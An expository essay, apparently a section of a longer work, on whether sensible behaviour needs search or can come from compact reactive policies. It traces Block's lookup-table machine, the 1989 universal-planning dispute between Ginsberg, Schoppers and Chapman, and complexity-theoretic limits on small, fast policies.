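Block anticipated the objection that his machine could not exist and replied that it didn't matter, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. One logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, just as a definition of life that included paper clips would be wrong no matter how rare paper clips were.

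Block also considers whether the link between sensible replies and intelligence might be a scientific law. He argues that such a law would belong to psychology, whereas the limits on storage and signalling belong to physics. We can imagine a world with different physics but the same human psychology. His machine could exist there, so the supposed law would fail in that world.

Block adds that the machine might be physically possible after all. He says nothing known in 1981 ruled out a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, and the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head there. Shieber replies that the holographic limit holds however finely matter divides. Bekenstein's formula limits a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres to about 2 × 10^68 bits, enough for a table covering less than 14 seconds of speech. A store that reached the limit would be a black hole,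 and Block himself says the machine would become impossible if it collapsed into one. On Shieber's figures, a table for an hour's conversation is far beyond that point.

Other philosophers deny that Turing offered a definition. Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), points out that Turing claimed only to give a criterion for thinking, and that he wouldn't have wanted passing the test to be necessary for thinking, since a thinking machine might fail by being too unlike a person. If Turing claimed only that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks, a machine in some other possible world is not a counterexample. Copeland and Diane Proudfoot repeat the argument in a 2009 paper that McDermott quotes. McDermott agrees that Turing wasn't defining anything, but says he can't see what difference the possible worlds make.

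Some evidence suggests that Turing would have objected to the table on practical grounds. In a 1952 radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman said that it would be easy to program a computer to analyse chess completely, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that the real technical difficulty lay in "this time factor". In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot follows Copeland in using these remarks to reply to Block. The reply is that nobody could build a large enough table, and if somebody did, it would take years to produce an answer. The claim about time is clearly right for a machine that scans its whole tape. A strategy tree avoids the scanning, but one with 10^750 entries would be so large that signals would still take far too long to cross it.

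Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and that passing the test therefore doesn't strictly entail intelligence. He replaces the definition with the *compact conception*, under which an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had dismissed conditions of this kind as ad hoc and as a concession that what happens inside the machine matters. Shieber answers that the condition just states precisely that the agent has not memorized its replies. He also argues that a judge can check it from outside, because any machine that converses for longer than the critical length must satisfy it, whatever is inside it. By 2014 Shieber concludes that the objection from memorizing machines is invalid. His earlier paper claims only that Block's argument fails, and allows that some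 other argument against the test might succeed. I think the evidence suggests that this more limited claim is safer.

Block himself offers a candidate for that other argument. He imagines a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movements of every elementary particle in that person's body. He considers this machine unintelligent too, although it has no table. The storage it needs doesn't grow exponentially, since the same apparatus that simulates an hour might simulate a decade by solving the same equations repeatedly, so it would be intelligent under the compact conception. Whichever verdict is right, the storage limit rules out memorized replies but doesn't exclude any method of calculating them.

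McDermott questions the verdict on the table itself. If scientists had a computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table with the same replies, much as recording the search program's moves produces a table for noughts and crosses. He argues that anyone who credits the model with mental states should also credit the table with them, since the table is only a version of the same program optimized for a short life. This argument doesn't depend on whether the table could fit in the universe.

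In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, David Dowe and Alan Hájek (1997) propose that a candidate should have to do more than behave well. As McDermott summarizes the proposal, the program must also be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world, which a table of every conversation fails to do. An examiner would have to look at the program to check this, whereas on Shieber's argument a long enough conversation already excludes the table. The size requirement is stricter in one respect, because it could also exclude a very large collection of stored replies that somebody had managed to build, while physics rules out only programs too big for the universe.

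Neither condition is enough alone. ELIZA's 200 lines would satisfy almost any limit on size, but it can't hold a conversation for long. A program that met both conditions might search through possible replies, or it might be a compressed reactive policy.

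## Replacing rows with rules: the universal-planning dispute

No table could hold the sum of every long list of numbers, yet people learn to add such lists in primary school, and they do it without searching. Levesque, a computer scientist, used this example in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) to reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined sitting in a room, receiving messages in Chinese and using a book to look up which characters to write in reply. His answers would read like a native speaker's, although he understood no Chinese. Levesque asked what such a book would have to contain, and he replaced the Chinese with sums to make the question manageable.

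The person in Levesque's room receives twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum. The first book Levesque considers has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers, with the sum at the last level. This strategy tree has (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to hold 10^100 sums, although the twenty numbers themselves fit on one page. He thought engineers at the time could build a store of at most about 10^20 numbers, which is only enough for the sums of every pair of ten-digit numbers. If the store held sums for lists of twenty instead, the chance that it included a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10^180.

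The second book is a pamphlet with four short procedures and a 100-entry table that gives the sum of any two single digits. The first procedure looks up two digits in the table. The second uses the first to add a digit to a three-digit number. To add 7 to 058, for example, the reader looks up 7 and 8, gets 15 and keeps the 5, then looks up the carried 1 and the 5, gets 06 and keeps the 6, and finally looks up 0 and 0. The answer is 065. The third procedure adds all twenty digits in a column this way, and the fourth works through the ten columns from right to left. The whole sum takes 10 × 20 × 3 = 600 lookups. The reader never proposes possible totals and compares them, so the pamphlet is a compressed reactive policy.

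Levesque then varies the size of the table. A reader could take two digits at a time with a 100 × 100 table, or work in binary with a 2 × 2 table. A reader with a device that stored all 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers could treat each number as a single digit in base 10^10. Levesque counts all these methods as adding, because a small change to the instructions would extend them to lists of any length.

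He also makes the stronger claim that once the full table is ruled out, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. In his view, any general procedure that does this counts as addition, however odd it looks. (For multiplication, he mentions a method from 1962 that needs about *n*^1.58 operations for two *n*-digit numbers, where the school method needs about *n*^2.) Levesque doesn't prove that no other kind of procedure exists. He concludes that Searle would understand Chinese if he memorized a book that really worked. Even if he is wrong about Searle, the example shows that ruling out the table forces some processing of the input, and that this processing need not be search.

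### From rows to gates

Addition may be an unusually orderly task. In 1989, Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that most policies have no short set of rules.

Ginsberg, then a researcher at Stanford, objected to a proposal for controlling robots in places where plans go wrong. *AI Magazine* printed his article and two replies in the same issue.

A classical planner takes a starting state and a goal and produces a sequence of actions. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed a planner that takes only a goal and works out a reaction to each situation that might arise, so that the robot can carry on after an accident or even sabotage. He called this a *universal plan* because it compactly represents every classical plan for that goal.

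Ginsberg defines a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. The last condition excludes entries such as "think about it and then decide". A universal plan stored row by row would be a state table, but its supporters had more compact formats in mind. Schoppers used decision trees, and others used circuits of logic gates. Ginsberg therefore had to extend the counting argument from rows to circuits.

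His gates have two binary inputs and one output. Two inputs have four combinations, and a gate can answer each with 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 types of gate. Suppose the agent has *n* binary sensors and has to decide only whether to act. There are 2^*n* possible sensor readings, and a policy assigns yes or no to each, which makes 2^(2^*n*) policies. To specify a circuit of *g* gates, a designer chooses a type for each gate, then chooses which of the *g* + *n* available signals feeds each of the 2*g* gate inputs and the final output. The number of circuits is therefore at most

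$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+1}.$$

Different policies need different circuits, so circuits of *g* gates can't cover every policy until this number reaches 2^(2^*n*). Taking logarithms gives

$$4g+(2g+1)\log_2(g+n)=2^n.$$

For 20 sensors, the solution is about 31,000 gates. For 40, it is about 1.5 × 10^10, so doubling the sensors multiplies the gates by about half a million. Ginsberg's general version allows *a* different actions, but the growth is exponential in *n* for any *a*. So accepting slightly inaccurate actions, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, wouldn't help, he says, because even deciding whether to move at all needs this many gates.

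Describing a circuit of 31,000 gates takes about as many bits as writing out a table with 1,048,576 rows, because each row holds one bit, while specifying a gate and its connections takes about 34. With 30,000 gates, a designer could build fewer than one in 2^36,000 of the possible policies for 20 sensors, so nearly all of them need more gates than that.

### Typical policies and needed policies

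The count proves that almost all functions are incompressible, but not that the policies an agent needs are among them. A typical policy in Ginsberg's sense looks as if its actions were chosen by a coin toss for every sensor reading, and no robot needs a policy like that. A circuit needs only one gate to make a robot brake when its front or side sensor is on, however many other sensors the robot has. Levesque's twenty numbers make 680 inputs in binary, and a typical yes-or-no function of 680 inputs needs more than 10^200 gates. But a circuit can add the numbers with fewer than 4,000 gates, using 19 additions of at most 38 bits and five gates per bit.

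It is hard to prove that a particular function is incompressible. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions of *n* binary inputs need about 2^*n*/*n* gates, but theorists have failed to prove, for specific functions, that the number of gates must grow faster than a polynomial (Wikipedia, *Circuit complexity*).

Ginsberg accepted that a useful policy could be much smaller than the average policy, if only because a sensor might report "You should take action 1 now." But he thought anyone who expected autonomous agents' policies to be compact had to defend that expectation, and he gave examples to show why he doubted they would be.

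In one example, a robot has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 situations, and sensors that report only whether each block has a clear top give little help in choosing among actions. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had found a universal plan for this task by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was already in place and which block to move first to clear another. Ginsberg found this unsurprising, because the added sensors did most of the computation needed to choose an action.

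In Ginsberg's chess example, a player plans to attack the opponent's queen, force a reply and then give mate. If the opponent leaves the queen where it is, the player can assume that capturing it will win, and needn't work out how. A universal plan, however, must already contain an answer to every combination of good and bad moves. Ginsberg adds that moving one piece by a square can completely change the best move, so he sees no reason to expect a reasonable number of gates to express the plan.

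That last step is weak, because a policy can be sensitive to every small change and still be compact. For example, a policy might act exactly when an odd number of sensors are on. Changing any one sensor reverses the decision, yet a chain of 19 XOR gates computes this policy for 20 sensors, and 39 gates do it for 40. Chess may well be harder, but the sensitivity of its best moves to small changes doesn't establish that.

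Ginsberg's remaining objection uses an example Schoppers had given to motivate universal plans, in which a baby wanders among the blocks and knocks them over. Ginsberg supposes that the baby keeps moving the first block while he fetches the second. After a few rounds, he might carry both blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The choice could depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is, since he can discipline his own child more effectively than someone else's. This example is closer to the trouble with open-ended environments, where the number of gates is only part of the problem because the designer may also not know which features will matter.

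### The same count applied to planners

A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, and Ginsberg asks whether his argument shows that planning is impossible too. The worry is justified, because there are at most 2^*L* programs of *L* bits, so short planners can produce only a tiny fraction of all policies, just as small circuits can. Ginsberg replies that people seem to solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that a machine might copy their methods. He calls this argument delicate and says it depends partly on the environment behaving predictably. But a predictable environment also helps a reactive policy, so the count alone is no reason to prefer a planner.

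A planner may still have an advantage because it can take longer to compute. Ginsberg assumes that his circuits respond almost instantly, whereas a planner can use the same gates repeatedly before it acts. A small planner could therefore follow a policy that only a huge circuit could compute immediately. This is an argument against reactive policies only if agents need policies of this kind, and counting all possible functions can't show that they do.

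Ginsberg's practical conclusion is milder than his title. He objects to working out a response to *every* situation, but says he would not argue against preparing for all the reasonably likely ones, or even the "vaguely likely ones". He also accepts approximate universal plans, which sometimes choose a poor action, for tasks such as walking or playing a video game, where a fast response matters most. He considers them too restrictive for cognitive tasks, because the agent can't improve its choice by thinking for longer. But he suggests defining cognitive behaviour as behaviour that extra thinking can improve. On that definition, a policy that never thinks for longer is non-cognitive however well it performs, so we can't use the definition to identify tasks the policy can't do.

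Nilsson had suggested making "plan" one of the actions, so that the agent would call a planner whenever it had no ready answer. Ginsberg agrees that this avoids the difficulty, but says it turns the universal plan into a compressed store of plans the agent already has. He doubts that finding an entry in such a store accounts for most of the computation needed to decide what to do, and expects that handling cases with no entry takes more.

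### Stored reactions and variables

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, accepts the comparison of his plans to a cache, a store of precomputed answers that saves time but uses more memory. He says that Ginsberg argues from one extreme, where the agent uses more time to save space. Schoppers considers both extremes undesirable and defends using more space. His plans also store reactions for classes of situations, so their size depends on the number of classes the task requires, which can be far smaller than the number of situations.

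In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), Schoppers quantified the difference. Ginsberg had assumed that the sensors are independent, so that every combination of readings can occur. This is far from true in a world of blocks where no block can rest on two others at once. If one sensor for each ordered pair of blocks reports whether the first is on the second, nine blocks need 72 sensors, which gives 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, combinations of readings. Schoppers puts the number of possible states for *N* blocks at roughly *N*^*N*, or about 4 × 10^8 for nine.

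Schoppers finds that the size of an average plan grows in proportion to *w*/log *w*, where *w* counts only the states that can occur. This is still exponential in the number of blocks, *N*. But his actual universal plans for the blocks world grew only as *N*^3. Ignoring constant factors, that is 729 for nine blocks and 91,125 for 45 blocks, while *N*^*N* for 45 blocks is about 10^74.

Schoppers attributes the difference to variables. A rule might say that if any block *x* is on the block the robot needs, the robot should move *x* to the table. Without variables, a designer would have to write this rule separately for each pair of blocks, which makes 1,980 rules for 45 blocks. Schoppers's general estimate for the size of a plan with variables is

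$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{w}{\log w}\right)^{1/\log_p\left(p+(b-1)v\right)}\right).$$

Here *p* is the number of an action's preconditions, *v* is the number of those that introduce a new variable, and *b* is the number of objects each variable could stand for. With *p* = 2, *v* = 1 and *b* = 7, the exponent is 1/log₂ 8 = 1/3, so an estimate of 10^30 falls to 10^10. With no variables, the exponent is 1 and the estimate stays the same. The saving therefore depends on a regularity in the task, which is that the same reaction suits many objects.

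### A program that stacks the blocks

The other reply came from David Chapman, a graduate student at MIT. He and Philip Agre had built Pengi, a program that plays a video game. Ginsberg had classed it as an approximate universal plan. In their paper *Pengi*, they describe the program as very simple machinery that engages in complex, apparently planned activity without an explicit model of the world.

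Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, points out that Ginsberg's count isn't specific to sensors and actions. The same reasoning would imply that computation must grow exponentially with the number of pixels in vision and the number of records in business data processing. Neither conclusion holds, because these tasks aren't arbitrary functions. Many inputs never occur, and a program can sort the rest into categories with little computation. Chapman adds that Ginsberg relies on the same kind of regularity when he defends planning.

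Chapman's second objection is that a universal plan, unlike Pengi, has no memory and so can't respond differently to identical sensor readings. He cites a result by John Tsotsos that a small amount of memory can reduce the circuitry for certain visual tasks from exponential to linear in the number of pixels. Chapman therefore denies that Pengi is "reactive", a word he uses for systems without memory, although a compressed reactive policy may have memory.

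To illustrate the point, he wrote a program for the fruitcake problem in one day and called it Blockhead. (Block's conversing machine, which philosophers also call Blockhead, is unrelated.) The program has a visual system and a central circuit of 152 gates. The circuit gets information about the scene only through five *visual markers*, which are pointers to places in the image. It can move a marker a fixed distance, jump it to the next object, place it on another marker, or have the visual system put it on a block with a given letter. The visual system reports what lies under each marker and whether two markers coincide.

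Chapman made the task slightly more general, so that Blockhead copies whatever stack stands farthest to the right:

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table and up one block, then jumps it to the right until there is nothing further. The marker is now on the bottom block of the model.
2. It reads that block's letter and finds another block with the same letter.
3. If anything is on top of the block it has found, it moves the pile to the table, one block at a time from the top.
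4. It places the block on the table, or on top of the copy if it has already started one.
5. It moves the first marker up one block. If the marker is over empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise it repeats the process from the second step.

Chapman ran Blockhead on 45 blocks, which he says have 45!, or about 10^56, configurations. He says Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, so it doesn't succeed by approximation. It never predicts the result of a move. More blocks require more steps, but the central circuit doesn't have to store anything about the extra arrangements.

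The 152 gates don't include the visual system, and Chapman admits that Blockhead read its input directly from the data that described the blocks, without interpreting an image. Ginsberg's complaint about Nilsson's sensors applies less here, however, because Chapman's visual operations are much less specific to the task. He considers all of them except letter recognition independent of the blocks world and consistent with what was known about human vision, and he says colours could be substituted for the letters. Including these operations in the count would not bring the explosion back either, since a circuit can check 45 blocks for a given letter with a number of gates proportional to 45.

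Chapman concludes that planning and universal plans are both intractable because of the representations they assume. AI programs usually described the scene by listing which block was on which, and the explosion came from treating every arrangement as a separate case. But a robot clearing a pile doesn't need to know which blocks are in it. Blockhead represents only what matters for the next action, so it treats states that differ in irrelevant ways as the same.

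He is more cautious about how far this approach extends. He grants that Pengi works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice and can't recognise certain kinds of new situation, though he regards these as limitations of Pengi and not of the research programme. He also says many tasks require making and using plans, and that Pengi's architecture is not good at solving problems. Blockhead, for example, could not cope with a baby who kept taking the blocks away.

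### What remained in dispute

Ginsberg (1989) begins *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* by distinguishing *pure reactive plans*, which specify an action for every situation, from *caching* reactive plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He thinks Chapman's reply accepts this distinction, even though Chapman would object to the word "plan".

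The distinction fits Nilsson's proposal well, since an agent with a partial store needs a planner for the situations the store doesn't cover. It fits Blockhead less well, because Blockhead specifies an action for every arrangement of the blocks, as a pure reactive plan does, and is still small. Blockhead does contain the results of earlier thinking, but Chapman did that thinking, and he stored a method instead of a list of answers. Blockhead is therefore a counterexample to the claim that covering every situation in the fruitcake problem requires an impractically large policy. It leaves open whether chess, or life with a baby, has a comparably short method.

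Blockhead also solves an easier problem than finding the shortest plan. When the block it needs is under others, it moves them all to the table, even if they are already in the right order, so it can take more moves than necessary. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, proved that finding the shortest plan in a standard version of the blocks world is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it in polynomial time. A small policy that always finished in the fewest moves would be a much stronger reply to Ginsberg than Blockhead is.

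In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Backstrom credited Ginsberg and Schoppers with great ingenuity but judged that their papers did not formally settle the question. Ginsberg had counted all policies but had not identified a task that needed a large one, while Schoppers and Chapman had shown that particular tasks have small ones. Settling even part of the question required a proof that, for some specific task, no policy could be both small and fast. Theorists later proved this under a widely accepted assumption about computational complexity.

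## Environments with no small and fast policy

A policy can easily be small if it has unlimited time to choose each action, or fast if it has unlimited storage. Under an assumption explained below, Jonsson and Backstrom proved that some planning problems have no policy that is both small and fast.

### A stored aid of limited size

Computer scientists call a quantity *polynomial* if it grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the size of the problem's description. For example, *n*^3 is polynomial and 2^*n* is exponential. At *n* = 100, *n*^3 is a million and 2^*n* is about 10^30. In this theory, a policy is small if its size is polynomial, and fast if it computes each action in polynomial time. This standard is generous, since even *n*^50 meets it. It applies only to families of increasingly large environments, because the table for any single finite environment has a fixed size.

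The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. In the larger class P/poly, the program may also consult a stored aid of polynomial length, called *advice*, which is the same for all inputs of a given size. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012) points out that the advice only has to exist, even if nobody has a method for computing it. A policy is also prepared in advance, by designers or a training procedure, and must then handle whatever state comes up, so if even the best possible advice wouldn't be enough, better training won't help.

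The standard hard problem here is *3SAT*. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Checking one choice is quick, but *n* variables allow 2^*n* choices, and no known method avoids exponential time on every formula. 3SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly. Every other problem in NP translates into 3SAT, so a fast method for 3SAT would solve them all.

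Advice for 3SAT couldn't just list the answers, because with 100 variables there are eight million possible clauses and about 2^8,000,000 formulas. It would have to contain something that helps with all of them, and a theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton makes it unlikely that polynomial advice could do this. They proved that if polynomial advice were enough to solve every problem in NP quickly, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy sorts problems by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in the question. In an NP problem, the question is whether there is a choice that works. On the second level, it may be whether there is a choice that works for every reply, and each further level adds another alternation. A collapse to the second level would mean that further alternations never make problems harder. Most theorists doubt that the hierarchy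 collapses, but nobody has ruled it out, and a proof that it doesn't would also show that P and NP differ.

### A huge tree or a slow planner

Jonsson and Backstrom describe an environment by a list of true-or-false features and a list of actions, each with preconditions and effects. Their universal plans may choose only actions that are possible in the current state, and must report success exactly when the goal holds. From any state where the goal is reachable, following the plan must reach it in a finite number of steps. They call this *acceptance-completeness* and treat it as the minimum requirement for a universal plan.

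A plan that has to be fast but not small can be a decision tree. For every state, the designer works out a shortest solution and stores its first action. The tree tests one feature at each level, so with 100 binary features the agent finds the stored action after 100 tests. But the tree is still a table of every state, so it has 2^100 entries.

If a policy only has to be small, it can be a planner that finds a shortest solution from the current state, carries out the first action, discards the rest and starts again. The same planner works for every environment, so its size is constant. Some solutions have exponentially many steps, but the planner can generate them one action at a time, so its working memory stays polynomial, although its running time may not.

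It matters that the planner looks for *shortest* solutions. In what is essentially Jonsson and Backstrom's example, an agent has to open a door in a room that also contains an irrelevant lamp. A planner that ignores plan length might always propose switching the lamp on or off before opening the door. Each plan would work if carried out in full, but an agent that carries out only the first action of each will switch the lamp on and off forever. With shortest solutions, every action brings the agent one step closer to the goal.

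In environments where a program can find shortest solutions in polynomial time, the planner is both small and fast. The open question was whether environments without such a program might still have another policy that is small and fast.

### An environment that holds every formula

To show that some environments have no small and fast policy, Jonsson and Backstrom built one environment for each number of variables *n*, in which every 3SAT formula on those variables is a possible starting state. Each variable has two features, "set to true" and "set to false", and each possible clause has one feature, "satisfied". A clause has three places, and each place can hold any of the *n* variables or its negation, so there are (2*n*)^3 = 8*n*^3 possible clauses.

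For a given formula, the starting state has no variables set, and every clause that is *not* in the formula is already marked as satisfied. The agent can set an unset variable to true or false. It can also mark a clause as satisfied once some variable has a value that makes the clause true. The goal is to mark every clause. No action can undo another, so each feature switches on at most once, and no solution takes more than 8*n*^3 + 2*n* steps.

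With three variables, for instance, there are 216 possible clauses and 222 features. Suppose the formula has two clauses, one requiring that at least one variable be true and the other that at least one be false. The agent could finish in four steps by setting *x* to true and *y* to false, then marking the two clauses. With 100 variables, a solution may take up to 8,000,200 steps, which is far fewer than the about 10^30 ways of setting the variables.

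Now suppose that each of these environments had a small, fast, acceptance-complete policy. Anyone could then use it to decide whether a formula is satisfiable:

1. Write down the starting state for the formula.
2. Ask the policy for an action, work out the resulting state, and repeat until the policy reports success or gives up.
3. Answer "yes" if it reported success, and "no" otherwise.

The agent can reach the goal only if the formula is satisfiable, and an acceptance-complete policy always reaches a reachable goal, so the answer is correct. The policy takes polynomial time per action and a polynomial number of actions, so the whole procedure runs in polynomial time. The formula affects only the starting state, so one policy serves every formula with *n* variables and can act as the advice for that size. 3SAT would then be in P/poly, along with the rest of NP, and the polynomial hierarchy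 would collapse by Karp and Lipton's theorem.

An environment can have very long solutions and still have a small and fast policy. Bäckström and Jonsson describe a binary counter with *n* features and *n* actions, in which each action adds one to the number. With 30 features, counting from zero to the highest number takes more than a billion actions, but only one action is possible in each state, so a policy only has to find that action. The 3SAT environment has far shorter solutions but is harder for a policy, because the agent can't undo a bad choice. Before setting *x* to true, it would have to know whether the rest of the formula can still be satisfied.

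Each state in the 3SAT environment has a plan short enough to write out in full, but no small, fast policy covers all the states. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson conclude in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that even a small reactive plan need not give quick access to later actions. An agent may be able to find its next action quickly even though nobody has a fast way to find its millionth without going through all the earlier ones.

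### The limit applies to search as well

The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it applies to sets of rules and neural networks. Jonsson and Backstrom note that it also applies to plans with variables, which Schoppers had used to make his plans small. A planner that must stop after polynomial time is also a small, fast policy, so it must fail from some solvable state in some of these environments. The planner that discards all but the first action of its plan succeeds only because it has unlimited time.

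Jonsson and Backstrom's environments are specific tasks that require a huge universal plan if the agent must act quickly. Ginsberg's counting argument doesn't identify any such tasks. But a planner that must act equally quickly does no better in these environments, so the result doesn't show that planners are better than reactive policies of the same speed.

The 3SAT environment favours search, but only for agents that may take exponential time over an action. The environment's rules and a general planner together make a short program, while every fast policy that works must be enormous. This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues, who expected a penalty on description length to favour search and a penalty on running time to disfavour it.

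### The fewest moves, and random ones

Even in a simple environment, a stricter standard of success can make a small, fast policy impossible. Chapman's program Blockhead uses a small circuit to copy any stack of blocks, though it sometimes takes more moves than necessary. In 1994 Bart Selman considered policies that must always use the fewest moves. Jonsson and Backstrom report his result that, for some goal in the blocks world, no such policy is both small and fast unless NP is contained in P/poly. Gupta and Nau's hardness result had left open the possibility of doing the hard computation once and storing the results compactly, which Selman's theorem makes unlikely.

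Selman also looked briefly at universal plans with an internal state, which would answer Chapman's complaint that universal plans have no memory. Jonsson and Backstrom describe the results as "not encouraging".

A more promising approach is to let the agent use randomness when choosing actions. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) studied *symmetric* environments, in which the agent can always undo an action by taking another. The blocks world and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle are symmetric under suitable descriptions, but the 3SAT environment is not, because the agent can never unset a variable.

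Their policy for these environments is a random walk. At each step the agent lists the states it could reach with one action and moves to one at random. It stops when it reaches the goal or has walked for so long that the goal is probably out of reach. The policy is tiny and each choice is quick. The agent can always retrace its steps, so no choice traps it, and the walk will eventually find a path to the goal if one exists.

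The random walk may take a long time to reach a solution. Jonsson and colleagues bound its expected length by the number of states times the number of connections between them. The bound is about 540 million steps for ten true-or-false features and about 6 × 10^17 for twenty. To be 90% sure that no solution exists, the agent must allow ten times as many steps. Better estimates of the number of connections reduce these figures, but some symmetric problems have exponentially long shortest solutions, so no method could finish them quickly. The random walk therefore still takes exponential time, but the agent spends it acting instead of computing.

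In experiments, Jonsson and colleagues compared a planner based on this idea with Graphplan, a deterministic planner. Neither was consistently faster, and no single property of a problem reliably predicted how well the random planner would do.

### When even a poor policy must be large

A policy that solved every formula except one would not be acceptance-complete. Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem doesn't establish how many formulas a small, fast policy must fail to solve, or whether an agent is likely to meet them, so it leaves open whether small policies could still do reasonably well.

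*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) showed that this hope can fail too. It considers environments with *factored dynamics*, in which each feature of the next state depends only on the action and a few features of the present state. Such an environment has a short complete description, even though its number of states is exponential in the number of features. Earlier work had shown that computing a good policy from the description is hard. That left open the possibility that every such environment has a compact policy that is merely hard to find, just as a valid three-colouring of a map is short to write down but can take very long to work out.

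The construction uses a game between two players, Arthur and Merlin. Merlin has unlimited computing power and wants to convince Arthur that the answer to some question is "yes". Arthur, who has only polynomial time, sends Merlin randomly chosen challenges, reads the replies, and then accepts or rejects. If the answer is "yes", Merlin can always convince Arthur, but if it is "no", Arthur almost certainly rejects, whatever Merlin replies. Earlier researchers had proved that such a game exists for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

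Allender and colleagues turn this game into an environment. The state is a complete record of Arthur's computation. The agent plays Merlin, choosing each bit of his replies, and earns a reward if Arthur accepts. Each bit of Arthur's computation depends on only a few bits from the step before, so the dynamics are factored. The best expected reward equals the probability that Arthur accepts when Merlin plays perfectly.

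Suppose a circuit of polynomial size could always earn at least a fraction 1/*a* of the best possible reward, where *a* may itself grow polynomially. Then one could answer a hard question by playing the game *a* times with the circuit as Merlin, and saying "yes" if Arthur ever accepts. If the true answer is "yes", the probability that every game fails is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{a}\right)^{a}\le\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37.$$

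If the answer is "no", Arthur accepts even once with probability at most *a*/2^*n*, which is negligible. Small circuits could then solve every problem in PSPACE, which theorists consider very unlikely. With *a* = *n*^3 and *n* = 100, the circuit would need to earn only a millionth of the best possible reward. The theorem rules out such circuits for infinitely many values of *n*, but it doesn't identify those values.

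This result is much stronger than a limit on perfect policies, and it requires a weaker assumption than Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem does, because PSPACE contains NP. Allender and colleagues add that one can choose the underlying problem so that every small circuit does very badly on a non-negligible fraction of states.

Running time can still replace storage here. An agent could find Merlin's best reply by checking every possible continuation of the game one at a time, which needs little memory but exponential time. An agent that searched for only polynomial time would do as badly as any other small circuit. The environment is also very artificial, since Arthur's computation plays the role of the world, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it resembles any environment in which someone might want to use an agent.

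### Networks with a fixed number of layers

A neural network with a fixed number of layers is more limited than P/poly, because it can carry out only a fixed number of operations in sequence. Researchers can prove some limits on such networks without assuming anything about the polynomial hierarchy.

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) describes an environment whose state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the environment doubles the number and drops the whole part, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. The agent earns a reward whenever the first digit after the point is 1. It can choose action 0, which only shifts the digits, or action 1, which also adds 2^−*H* and slightly reduces the reward. *H* is the number of steps over which future rewards matter much.

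If *H* = 4 and the state is 0.10110, action 1 shifts the digits to give 0.0110, then adds 1 in the fourth place to give 0.0111. That 1 will reach the first place three steps later and earn a reward. In general, the agent should take action 1 exactly when digit *H* + 1 is 0. This digit alternates between 0 and 1 as the state increases from 0 to 1, so the graph of the best policy has 2^(*H*+1) pieces. The graph of the environment's dynamics has at most three pieces for each action.

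A network with one hidden layer of *d* standard units can produce a graph with at most *d* + 1 pieces. Dong and colleagues proved that the number of pieces a policy needs to earn at least 92% of the best possible reward grows exponentially with *H*. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore needs a width that grows exponentially with *H* to earn that much.

But "look at digit *H* + 1" is a very short rule. A program can find the digit by doubling the number *H* times, without comparing any futures, so this environment does have a small, fast policy, though not a small one with few layers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a network with about *H* layers could represent the solution, but they found such networks hard to train even on a toy problem.

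Their environment also lets us calculate the trade-off between storage and time exactly. Suppose the agent uses the environment's dynamics to look *k* steps ahead, then judges the resulting states with a stored *Q-function*, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state. Dong and colleagues proved that a Q-function with 2^(*H*−*k*+1) pieces is enough for the agent to act optimally. An agent that tries every sequence of *k* actions must check 2^*k* sequences. For *H* = 20, this gives the following figures.

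| Steps of look-ahead | Pieces in the stored function | Action sequences to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,097,152 | 1 |
| 5 | 65,536 | 32 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 64 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |

Each extra step of look-ahead halves the storage and doubles the computation. A more efficient planner might not need to check every sequence, and a program that used the short rule would need neither the storage nor the search.

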